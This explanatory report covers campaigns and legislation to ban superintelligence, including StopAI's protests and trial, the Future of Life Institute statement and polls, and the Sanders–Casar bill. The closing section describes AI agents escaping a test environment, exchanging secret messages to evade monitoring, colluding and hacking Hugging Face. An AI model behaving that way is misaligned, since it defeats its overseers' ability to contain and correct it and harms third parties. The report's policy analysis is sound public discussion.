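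The group is encouraged by a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. The organiser was more cautious, and expected that most Americans don't yet feel strongly about it, since answering a poll requires no commitment.

After winning in the United States, StopAI would help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully, and it says campaigners should be prepared to die doing so. MIRI rejects a halt by the United States alone because others would soon catch up. StopAI answers that campaigners have to start there because all the leading companies are American.

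### The blockade and the hunger strikes

In October 2024 StopAI announced a sit-in in front of the gate at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The organiser said the protesters planned to return after every arrest until a judge kept them in jail, and then to argue at trial that the danger from AI had made the blockade necessary.

The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), StopAI's members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

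Reichstadter was no longer in StopAI when he began the best-known hunger strike, outside Anthropic's headquarters, on 1 September 2025. He had left in August amid internal disputes, according to Morgan (2026), though StopAI later said it had removed him, and some news reports still treat him as a member. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, admit that AI might cause extinction and call for an end to its development. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down, and neither company had responded by then.

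### Kirchner's disappearance and the attack on Altman's home

That autumn StopAI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because very frightened people tend to "shut down". Kirchner disliked the change. In November he walked out of a planning meeting, and later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, Kirchner hit Hall several times in the head, Morgan reports. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him, and he then vanished.

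A member of StopAI warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to "murder people" there, but StopAI's members told Morgan that they knew of no specific threat. Friends of Kirchner, who was 27, said he was consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

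In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Goldman reports that the suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. He had also asked on StopAI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

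Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of the groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment. Two cases are too few to settle the disagreement, but some people in StopAI came close to Weiss-Blatt's view. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly asked campaigners to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

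In its proposal, StopAI promises never to turn violent, but it gives a mostly practical reason, that violence doesn't work. It adds that peaceful disobedience "may not work either". That reason may not be enough for someone who believes everyone is about to die and loses faith in peaceful methods. The group gave a better reason at a vigil in late 2025, where a speaker said that the lives of people who work at AI companies are sacred too.

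### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, was among the people who sat in front of OpenAI's chained door. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that she and Reichstadter went to court in November 2025, where a judge postponed the case. Earlier that month, an investigator had walked on stage at a public event to serve Altman with a subpoena. StopAI was delighted and said that a jury of ordinary people would now consider the threat of extinction for the first time in history. The court threw out the subpoena in December.

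Kaufmyn became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026), her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California the defendant generally also has to show that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. These requirements are hard for StopAI to meet. The organiser thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year, and had wanted the defence to rest on harms AI is already causing as well as on extinction.

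Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, gave expert evidence, but the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The charges, all misdemeanours, were:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". But the jurors might have believed everything Russell told them and still doubted that padlocking one door would prevent extinction, so the verdict doesn't show that they thought AI was safe.

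She had faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and expected to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, and that she would challenge the order to stay away. Press coverage of the case mentions no appeal against the conviction itself.

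Kaufmyn was due to enter jail on 14 August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) carried an interview with her from her cell and described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. She said that AI may kill everyone, but spoke more about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza. A proof that superintelligence was safe would address only the risk of extinction. StopAI has begun to direct its protests at San Francisco's City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

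### Whether radicals help moderates

PauseAI's leaders think more radical groups can help their cause. Others fear that radicals discredit everyone associated with them. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested both ideas in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and about another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied.

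Support for the moderates went up when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims didn't have this effect. If the same holds for AI, StopAI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI's temporary one look reasonable, and any help comes from StopAI's tactics, such as its use of chains and padlocks.

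The help may not amount to much. The participants gave their opinions just after reading short descriptions of two clearly separate groups, while PauseAI and StopAI have similar names and share a history. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore, who was in Washington to meet members of Congress, had to keep answering questions about a man she had never worked with. The experiments also measured what people said they supported, which may not carry over to votes or laws. StopAI's tactics are milder than the ones in the experiments, and few people have noticed them. About 20 of its members and only one news outlet came to the press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial began.

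## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement demands a ban and sets two conditions for lifting it, whereas StopAI names no evidence that would end the ban it wants. More than twice as many people have signed the statement as signed the 2023 letter.

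### What the sentence asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". A short introduction defines superintelligence in the usual way.

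The prohibition covers development as well as deployment. A company that built a superintelligence in a sealed laboratory and never sold it would still break the rule. Drug companies have more freedom, since they may invent a medicine and study it in the laboratory before they ask for permission to sell it. The stricter rule makes sense if the danger begins as soon as the system runs, as Yudkowsky believes, because a superintelligence, unlike a medicine, might leave the laboratory by itself.

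The word "will" makes the condition stricter than "can" would. Suppose scientists agree that a patient team with no competitors could build a safe superintelligence, but expect the companies actually building one to cut corners. The prohibition would stay, because they agree only that it can be done safely, not that it will be. The difference is easy to miss, and The Daily Beast misquoted the condition as "can be developed safely and controllably".

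The statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions hold. These conditions are a minimum, and meeting them would not oblige governments to lift the ban. Someone who thinks control is impossible can therefore sign the statement alongside someone who hopes to build a superintelligence in twenty years.

The press called this a ban, though the first sentence of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explains that it would last only until companies could deploy the technology safely. The institute's own launch release, which its website now dates to March 2026, is inconsistent. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but Max Tegmark,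 the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban it".

Tegmark's description is more accurate, since a ban that can be lifted under certain conditions is still a ban. But Russell is right that this one includes such conditions, so "conditional ban" is probably the fairest name.

### Who signed

More than 2,000 people had signed the statement when the Daily Beast reported its launch. The count had reached 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon afterwards, and 71,390 by late July 2026. The last figure includes 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected by running the same petition.

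The signatories the institute publicized come from groups that rarely sign the same statement. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and Meghan signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, are not listed as signatories in the launch release.

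The signatories don't all want the same thing. In the release, Bengio discusses what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently thinks the world might get there. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and says that by definition nobody could understand or control it, so he seems not to expect scientists to find a way. Moore considers building it immoral as well as dangerous, and the moral objection would remain even if scientists learned to control it.

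The operative sentence gives no reason for a ban, and the institute probably could not have got Bannon, Bengio and Moore to agree on one. The introduction instead lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to lost freedom and dignity to extinction. The operative sentence also omits everything that made the MIRI draft contentious, such as training limits, inspectors and the use of force. The demand for public buy-in also helps agreement by giving a say to people whose objections are not about safety. Moore, for example, could accept the scientists' verdict on safety and still withhold his support.

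Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI signed the statement although he would have written a different one. Mowshowitz signed in much the same spirit, and thinks the statement's purpose is to make it common knowledge that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. It serves that purpose quite well, but it is a poor guide to which law the signatories would support.

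### Who counts as a scientist, and how many must agree

The institute doesn't define "broad scientific consensus", and much depends on the definition. Suppose a company announces a plan to build a superintelligence, and pollsters ask 11,000 researchers whether the company will do it safely and controllably.

| Group | Number asked | Number who say yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in AI safety | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
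| Other AI researchers, at AI companies | 4,000 | 3,880 | 97% |
| Other AI researchers, elsewhere | 6,000 | 4,620 | 77% |
| Everyone | 11,000 | 9,050 | 82% |

One government counts every AI researcher as a scientist, treats 80% agreement as a broad consensus, and finds that the condition is met. A second also requires 80% but excludes anyone who works for an AI company, because their jobs may depend on the answer. It finds 74% agreement and keeps the ban. A third asks only safety specialists, who have studied the question most closely, and finds 55% agreement.

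All three readings are reasonable. Safety specialists know the most about the question, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. When Tegmark describes how he would regulate AI, he wants the judges to be independent experts with no financial interest, which favours the second reading. The Statement does not specify which reading is meant.

The word "safely" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe, and he asks for a very low risk of everyone dying, not zero risk. If safety can't be proven, a scientist who says superintelligence will be developed safely may mean that the chance of disaster is one in a hundred, or one in a million. Scientists can estimate that chance, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance other people should have to live with. That is presumably one reason for the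 second condition.

### What buy-in means, and whose

Public buy-in could mean a favourable opinion poll, a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a treaty that many countries ratify. These can easily give different results. Suppose 62% of Americans and 41% of people worldwide want to build superintelligence. An American legislator might call 62% strong buy-in. A diplomat from a country where most people object would say the condition had not been met, and would have a good argument, because everyone would share the risk of extinction while the first benefits would probably go to the country that built it.

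Companies can also try to persuade the public directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, recalls colleagues there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let them build it. The Statement has no rule against relying on a poll taken after a large advertising campaign.

### The 64% and the 5%

The institute launched the Statement together with a survey. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The launch release reports that 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% support the present course of unregulated development.

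The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that the 64% combines two answers. About 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", and about 34% wanted developers first to confirm that they could control it and make it safe. So only about a third of respondents chose something like the Statement's position, and nearly as many chose StopAI's.

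The 5% includes only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette put 16% in its "bought in" group, which also includes people content to leave development to normal business processes. That arguably describes the status quo, so 64% against 16% is the better comparison. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" counts everyone outside the 5%, including the undecided.

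Before answering, respondents also read a description of what superhuman AI might do, which said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and respondents took both seriously. 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Many people may have been forming an opinion on the spot. However, respondents who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious. 72% of those who scored highest on a test of this knowledge were in the "not bought in" group, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

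The survey also gives a rough idea of how much buy-in a safe superintelligence could get. If the 30% who said "never" did not change their minds, and everyone else supported it once scientists were satisfied that it was safe, support would reach 70%. Whether that counts as "strong" buy-in is again a matter of opinion.

### How other polls compare

Support for stopping superintelligence has been fairly steady. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported the 2023 YouGov survey that encouraged StopAI, in which 63% of 1,118 Americans wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters about prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about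 the Sanders-Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with support from 63% of Republicans.

The poll questions are worded too differently for a close comparison, but a permanent ban gets about as much support as a conditional one. Most respondents probably don't think much about the conditions for lifting a ban.

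Voters' support for a ban depends on the alternatives they are offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that also commissioned the 2023 survey. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred compulsory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it.

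This isn't a contradiction, because the ban that lost would have stopped every system stronger than today's, which is much more than the Statement asks for, and the standards that won explicitly included preventing AI from escaping human control. Voters seem to care more about somebody showing that AI is safe before companies build it than about whether the rule is called a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

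Poll questions about the speed of AI development draw milder answers. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. The support for protecting workers suggests that the public might reject a superintelligence because it would take their jobs, even if every scientist considered it safe.

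All of these polls are American, so they cover about 4% of the people a superintelligence might affect.

### Is it too vague to enforce?

The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and predicted that any version with working details "would not feel nice to sign".

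In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball calls both "ban" and "superintelligence" nebulous and says that any legal definition would cover things people want. He imagines a system that has solved most of mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and writes code and legal arguments better than anyone alive. He expects something like it by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears. He thinks legislators would in practice draw an arbitrary line a generation or two ahead, allowing GPT-6, for example, but banning GPT-7.

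In the online argument before the debate, Tegmark first replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended vague statements of values, arguing that people can use them to show they care and then work out specific plans. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate, which is true but doesn't show that the first campaigners should have waited.

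In the debate itself, Tegmark said instead that the law needn't define superintelligence. He proposed that a regulator like the one for medicines ask companies to demonstrate that a powerful system won't cause various harms, with independent experts weighing the harms against the benefits. He also cited nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

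Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark more or less agreed. This proposal is noticeably softer than the Statement. A panel of experts could approve an AI system that many other scientists opposed, and the public would have no separate say. The panel could also accept some risk in return for a large enough benefit, which the Statement doesn't provide for.

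Ball still objected. Aviation regulators, he said, check specific facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than asking anyone to prove that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write such a list for a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves, for instance by demanding proof that a model won't eliminate jobs. The demand for public buy-in makes this more likely, given how many Americans want the government to protect workers.

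MIRI has answered the charge of vagueness most fully. Scher and colleagues say their draft agreement describes what the Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". It includes numbers, inspectors and deadlines, so the objection that nobody could write the rules is wrong. But it also restricts research and permits attacks on data centres. It seems unlikely that most of the 71,390 signatories had that in mind, so Ball was right that the details would be less pleasant to sign.

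### Could anyone ever meet the conditions?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold back AI more or less for ever. Most earlier technologies did spread without a scientific consensus on safety or a public vote. But the reply StopAI could give also applies here, because people survived their mistakes with those technologies, and few of the inventors had warned that their inventions might kill everyone.

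Ball's version of the objection is harder to answer. He argues that researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and testing it under restraint. The Statement's ban would forbid that, so, like PauseAI's pause, it could block the research needed to lift the ban. Replying to Alexander's defence of the Statement, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The phrase "until proven safe", his shorthand for the first condition, worried him. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball.

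Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent, but Ball's preference is understandable. A conditional ban needs somebody to run the tests, judge the results and decide which experiments are too dangerous in the meantime, while someone campaigning for a permanent ban can leave these details for later.

The seriousness of the problem depends on where the ban begins. Mowshowitz would forbid only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence, and notes that the loudest critics don't expect any such work for years. On their own forecasts, then, the ban would restrict almost no work for now. Researchers could keep studying weaker systems, and might learn enough from them to satisfy other scientists. MIRI's position, which also fits the Statement, is to start the ban well below today's frontier to leave a large safety margin, so researchers would have far less to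 study.

### Would a ban need a dangerous central power?

Ball thinks governments would end up allowing one approved group to do the forbidden research. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of "a global governmental cartel", and he considers this dangerous in itself. He adds that without worldwide enforcement, somebody would build a superintelligence soon after it became possible. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) also describes a ban as both futile and potentially dangerous.

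Mowshowitz objected that Ball and Krishnan offer only a choice between building superintelligence at the first opportunity and creating a world body with unchecked power. Alexander asked why even the outcome Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon, another participant, pointed out that governments already forbid unsafe technologies without concentrating power in this way.

The Statement also makes no exception for Ball's monopoly, since it forbids anyone from developing superintelligence. But someone would have to enforce the prohibition, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose carries some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course carries more.

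Ball would rather rely on existing liability law, under which a company pays for the damage if it behaves recklessly. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case and that governments can reasonably regulate extreme risks in advance, but he doesn't find the evidence for extinction persuasive. So they disagree more about how likely superintelligence is to be lethal than about what a government should do if that is likely.

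### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its allies made the same demand in a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A coalition had written it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in late January. Its 33 principles cover human control, concentrated power, human relationships, liberty, and corporate responsibility.

One principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. It keeps both of the statement's conditions but changes "will" to "can", so scientists who trust the method but distrust the companies could now join that consensus. It also replaces "not lifted before" with "until", which sounds more like a promise that the ban will end once the conditions hold.

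Other principles are stricter and include no conditions for lifting them. They bar developers from designing systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously, and they require powerful systems to have an off switch. Read literally, they would forbid a self-improving superintelligence even if scientists and the public had both approved it.

Much of the rest of the Declaration has little to do with superintelligence. The coalition wants labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, protection for children, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. A legislature could pass most of these without deciding whether to prohibit more powerful AI, so the Declaration offers far more interim steps than the Statement does.

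The coalition is also broader. Hardin's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) lists Bannon, Rice, Bengio and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader among the first supporters, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. PauseAI later endorsed the declaration, as did Roman Yampolskiy, who believes a superintelligence cannot be fully controlled.

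Supporters had to give up less to join, because the document states that signatories agree with "the spirit of" the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Another, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, added its own statement about workers, which doesn't mention superintelligence.

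*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now has endorsements from 908 individuals and 313 organisations. One endorser is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later took charge of consumer AI at Microsoft. Endorsing the spirit of the principles doesn't commit him or Microsoft to halting any AI development.

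## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would ban superintelligence under federal law. Sanders is an independent, and Casar is a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

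Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar followed in the House a day later with H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

### The ban and the pause

HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, owning or funding a superintelligence. The ban would also cover less capable systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to evade a shutdown.

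The pause would apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, the same figure PauseAI uses. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. They could keep selling models already on the market but, as under PauseAI's proposal, might need an exception from officials to fix a dangerous fault in one through further training.

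The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Companies could then resume training stronger models, but they would have to send the department their plans before starting and get its approval before releasing the result, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This could continue until a model came close enough to superintelligence for the ban to apply. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

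PauseAI would wait until scientists learn how to build AI safely, but Sanders and Casar would end their pause once a new government department was ready. A president friendly to the industry could appoint a sympathetic secretary, fill the department's posts quickly and approve weak rules. Leaving the posts empty would prolong the pause, so even a president who opposed the department would have a reason to set it up.

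The bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Sanders and Casar left out the scientific consensus and public buy-in that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires, although Sanders had quoted both in an earlier bill. This puts them closer to StopAI, but they do less than StopAI to keep the ban from being reconsidered. They want an advisory board of experts to advise the department independently, and don't ask for officials who believe that control is impossible. A later Congress could also repeal the ban like any other statute.

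### How the definition changed

Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on the day of the announcement. It defines superintelligence differently from the release they issued on 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. Both definitions cover any system that passes either of two tests, one based on how it compares with people and the other on whether it could take power from them.

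| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range of abilities | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that don't qualify yet | included if someone could easily modify them to qualify | not mentioned |
| Power over humanity | could plan and carry out its "disempowerment" | could "destroy or disempower" it |
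| Power over the American government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

The first version describes a system closer to AGI than to superintelligence. It is looser than many definitions of AGI because a system could meet it by matching people across a broad range of tasks, even if it did badly at others. Poor long-term memory, which keeps some models from counting as AGI, would not exclude them under this version.

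The second version is stricter, but it still requires only that a system exceed human performance, while researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed it. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose officials test a model in 20 domains, and it beats the average adult in 18, the typical professional in 11 and the best living expert in 4. The model would be illegal if compared with average adults or typical professionals, because it exceeds them in most domains, but legal if compared with the best experts. The result also depends on how the domains are divided, since a model that excels at mathematics will exceed humans in more domains if the list counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately.

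The test of power is closer to MIRI's definition of superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, praised this part of the bill for targeting the kind of AI that could cause extinction without requiring Congress to predict how such an AI would work, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. But this test is as hard to apply safely as MIRI's definition, so officials would have to infer from a system's lesser abilities whether it could overthrow the government.

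On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the government uses that name for all AI, including chatbots, its officials will find it harder to explain what a ban on superintelligence forbids.

### Would GPT-6 Astra be legal?

If Astra is AGI, as Brockman says it may be, the first definition would probably have made it illegal on the day OpenAI released it. The definition might have covered Astra even if it isn't AGI, since a model that writes, programs and translates about as well as people do arguably matches them across a broad range of tasks.

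Under the second definition, a system must be better than people, not just as good. Astra might well exceed the average adult across most domains, but probably not the best expert in each. A company therefore could not tell from the definition alone whether its product was legal to sell.

Astra seems unlikely to meet the test of power in either version, unless "undermining" the government includes helping people hack it or spread propaganda. "Undermining" was probably too broad for a criminal law, and removing it makes the test clearer.

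The precursor characteristics are a bigger problem for Astra and its rivals. Roll Call, HK01 and TRT Haber between them list the abilities to:

- evade shutdown commands
- carry out unauthorised cyberattacks
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions or repeatedly improve itself
- automate AI research or greatly speed it up

An adviser who helped draft the bill told reporters that it aimed to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. Banning the abilities that lead to superintelligence makes sense if a superintelligence would be too dangerous to examine, but some of these abilities are already common. Any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie, and coding assistants do some of the work of AI research.

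Sanders and Casar stated in their September release that AI models can get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, some of today's models already have precursor characteristics, and a permanent ban would apply to them immediately. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a group that favours business-friendly AI laws, raised a similar objection. He said some executives might report that they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a de facto ban on AI.

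The department could avoid that result by repairing models, since its jobs would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the underlying ability often remains in its weights, and someone with the weights may be able to undo the training. Astra could probably stay on the market if officials accepted refusals as removal, but OpenAI might have to train a replacement from scratch if they required the ability itself to be gone.

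### Prison, dissolution and destruction

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard says this would apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions. In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so an engineer whose model was unexpectedly capable would have a defence that a manager who ignored warnings would not. Employees who don't make decisions could be banned from the AI industry for ten years.

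Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that the government would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. It could also seize the company's assets.

Max called the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Vagueness is a serious problem for a rule about exceeding human performance "across most domains", but much less so for the 10^25 limit, because companies can calculate how much computation they use. Detailed regulations might solve the problem, but the secretary's choice of which humans to compare a model with would then help determine who could go to prison.

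The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built. If Yudkowsky is right about what such a system could do, officials would be unable to destroy it. The power to destroy systems would be more useful against a model that met the legal definition but could not escape, or one whose weights were still in storage.

### The rest of the world

The bill would make it American policy to prevent anyone anywhere from developing superintelligence. The new department and the State Department would pursue international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. Neither the ban nor the pause would depend on other countries joining.

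Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He said relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese companies would continue development.

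American companies would lose more ground the longer the department took to open. The Department of Homeland Security began work about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it mostly took over existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit scarce experts, write rules and set up a model review system. That could easily take more than six months, which is how far MIRI estimates the United States is ahead of China. Sanders would presumably accept the delay, since he thinks the race itself is the danger, but Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

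### The Hugging Face breach as political evidence

Sanders and Casar's main evidence that companies are losing control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says more than 1,000 agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions. It quotes some of the messages, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

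The release also says that Anthropic and Meta had admitted to similar incidents. It says all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to that promise.

The breach is good evidence that OpenAI could not reliably contain or monitor its own agents. It also shows why approval before release isn't enough, since the agents did the damage during testing. An agency that watched AI systems throughout their development, as Sanders and Casar want, might have noticed the breach sooner or required better containment.

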